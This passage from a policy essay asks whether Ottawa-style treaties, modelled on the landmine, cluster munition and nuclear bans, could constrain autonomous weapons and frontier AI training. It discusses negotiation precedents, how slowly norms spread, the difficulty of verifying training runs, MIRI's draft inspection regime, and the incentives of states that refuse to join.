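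Negotiators of all three treaties agreed on the goal before they started, set a deadline, allowed votes and involved campaign groups, though less fully in the nuclear talks. They finished in seven to fifteen months. The voting rule let the nuclear treaty pass in 2017 despite one country's vote against it. Nobody called a vote in the other two negotiations, but Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of one encouraged governments to compromise.

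Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has grown since then. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the number of states that wanted negotiations had reached 76 by September 2026, and that 70 of them belonged to the consensus forum, a majority of its members. By November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the conference that month did no more than give a group of experts two years to draft an "instrument", according to JURIST. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

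Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the conference's last night, the draft still told governments to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Switzerland, the chair, defended the result as a significant step forward. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that governments will now have to pursue one elsewhere. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already said that the choice of forum mattered less than starting, and that one year would be enough.

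The main objection is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out. Human Rights Watch replies that any state could take part if it accepted the goal, and that more than half of the countries with stocks of cluster munitions joined the talks on those weapons. It also expects a strong treaty to create a stigma that influences states that reject it.

The evidence for that influence is mixed. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) supports the same route and argues that the cluster munitions treaty has made using the weapon more damaging to a government's reputation. But it notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. No nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that willing states can produce a treaty quickly, but that outsiders change their behaviour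 mainly when they don't value the weapon very much, as with landmines. A treaty on autonomous weapons may therefore have less influence on outsiders, because armies are still finding new uses for them.

Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a paper by a graduate student on the Thai foreign ministry's website, also recommends the Ottawa partnership between campaigners and middle powers. It proposes that Thailand host a forum on military AI for Southeast Asia. But it gives three reasons why the campaign against autonomous weapons has achieved less since 2013 than the landmine campaign did in a few years:

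- Landmine campaigners had data on civilian victims in Cambodia, whereas the harm from autonomous weapons was still mostly a prediction.
- Public pressure moved France and Britain away from the American position on landmines, but no permanent member of the Security Council has yet abandoned the consensus forum on AI weapons.
- Academics in the campaign wanted to warn about arms races, while its leaders wanted to talk only about protecting civilians.

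The first reason may be getting weaker. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found an AI targeting system had probably relied on old data listing the school as a military site. Campaigners can now point to real victims of AI in warfare. But people were already involved in the targeting decision, so a treaty that only required human approval might not have prevented the deaths.

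Governments have also banned a weapon before it had many victims. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, and the United States, Russia and China have joined it. The protocol came from the same consensus forum that is now stuck on autonomous weapons. But the great powers gave up little by accepting it, because their forces did not depend on such lasers.

An Ottawa-style ban on frontier training would be much less useful than one on weapons. Most of the countries likely to sign have no frontier developer, so they would be promising not to do something they don't do anyway. Critics make the same objection to the Ottawa landmine ban, but that treaty at least required members to destroy mines and clear land.

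### Is there time for refusers to adapt?

The successful precedents took a long time to change behaviour. The fall in the number of governments using landmines took until about 2015, eighteen years after the treaty was signed, and the tanker rules took roughly 25 years to cover almost all the world's shipping. The United States still hasn't joined the landmine ban after 29 years. These are among the best cases, so a typical norm probably spreads more slowly or not at all.

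Forecasts of AI progress allow much less time. MIRI's draft cites median expert forecasts ranging from 2028 to 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. MIRI thinks systems far beyond human ability could follow within months or a few years. The forecasts date from 2025, and rapid progress since then makes the earlier dates look more likely. If governments signed an AI treaty in 2028 and it spread as fast as the landmine ban, it would reach the same stage in the mid-2040s. That would be soon enough only if AI that can automate AI research arrived more than ten years after the latest of those median dates.

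Supporters of going ahead reply that the forecasts could be badly wrong, and that a government that does nothing because it expects to be too late will have no rules if progress slows. They add that companies can change their minds faster than states. Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits within five months of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a worse accident might have the same effect on the US government. A finished text would then save months of drafting.

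But a company's demands after an accident are easier to change than a government's view of what is acceptable, and an accident might come too late. A cap on AI development would give a norm more time to spread, but only the states whose refusal causes the problem could make a cap work.

Speed matters much less for some of the other goals. A right to challenge an automated decision helps people as soon as the law takes effect, and scientific assessments can be useful from the first edition. The fourth premise is necessary only when a regime cannot achieve its purpose until the countries that refused to join change course.

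Members still have to keep their own rules up to date. The definition of a landmine that governments wrote in 1997 still works today, but a safety test can become too easy within a year. MIRI's draft would let its technical body tighten some limits immediately, but the change would need the executive council's approval to last beyond thirty days. A coalition for common testing could adopt a similar procedure without either great power.

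### Can anyone see a violation?

Stigma works only if other people notice the offence. A landmine can leave a crater or an injured farmer for monitors to photograph, while training a model leaves no such evidence. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and suggest how many chips it holds, but they do not show whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

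MIRI replies that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make. Under its draft, inspectors would have physical access to large clusters and could demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Parties would offer asylum to people who reported violations and could interview researchers, since MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000.

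These methods might work well inside a treaty, but a non-party could turn the inspectors away, and members would have to rely on spying. Training runs would also become harder to detect as better techniques reduced the computing they need. If computing needs keep falling by two-thirds a year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a state to show that it is following a treaty it has not joined. The United States could show for years that it was not using landmines, because observers would probably have found evidence of any use. If the American government quietly asked its companies to respect a training limit, it could not easily prove that they had. Other countries might then give it no credit, and China would have little reason to show the same restraint.

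Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no form of oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The landmine ban works without inspectors because each member gains from clearing its own land. A cap on AI training is different because a state that complied could fall behind a cheating rival without knowing why.

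### What if refusing brings a lasting lead?

A country that keeps landmines gains a military advantage that its enemies can usually work around. Refusing a limit on AI might give a country a much larger advantage. If its AI systems could do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. The country would then have no reason to adopt the treaty's rules later, and other countries' disapproval would matter little to it.

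Finke identifies a similar problem among members. Unless they can shut down each other's chips, their main reason to keep their promises would be to protect their reputations. A good reputation is especially valuable to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade with the others, but Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain from trading with those without it.

However, the lead might not last, since Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones. They have learned partly from American models, though, and if the leading companies kept their best systems private, followers would have less to copy just as those systems became more useful for research.

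Great powers have sometimes given up a possible advantage. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Both times, rivals accepted the limits together, and one of them eventually left. These examples support talks between the United States and China more than a treaty without those two countries.

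MIRI's more fundamental reply is that nobody would win a race to build a system that nobody could control. American and Chinese leaders who believed this would have their own reasons to stop, however many other countries had signed a treaty, and more signatures would probably not persuade leaders who doubted it. Good evidence might. Scientists from other countries can help gather it without either government's permission, but they would need data from the companies to make it convincing.
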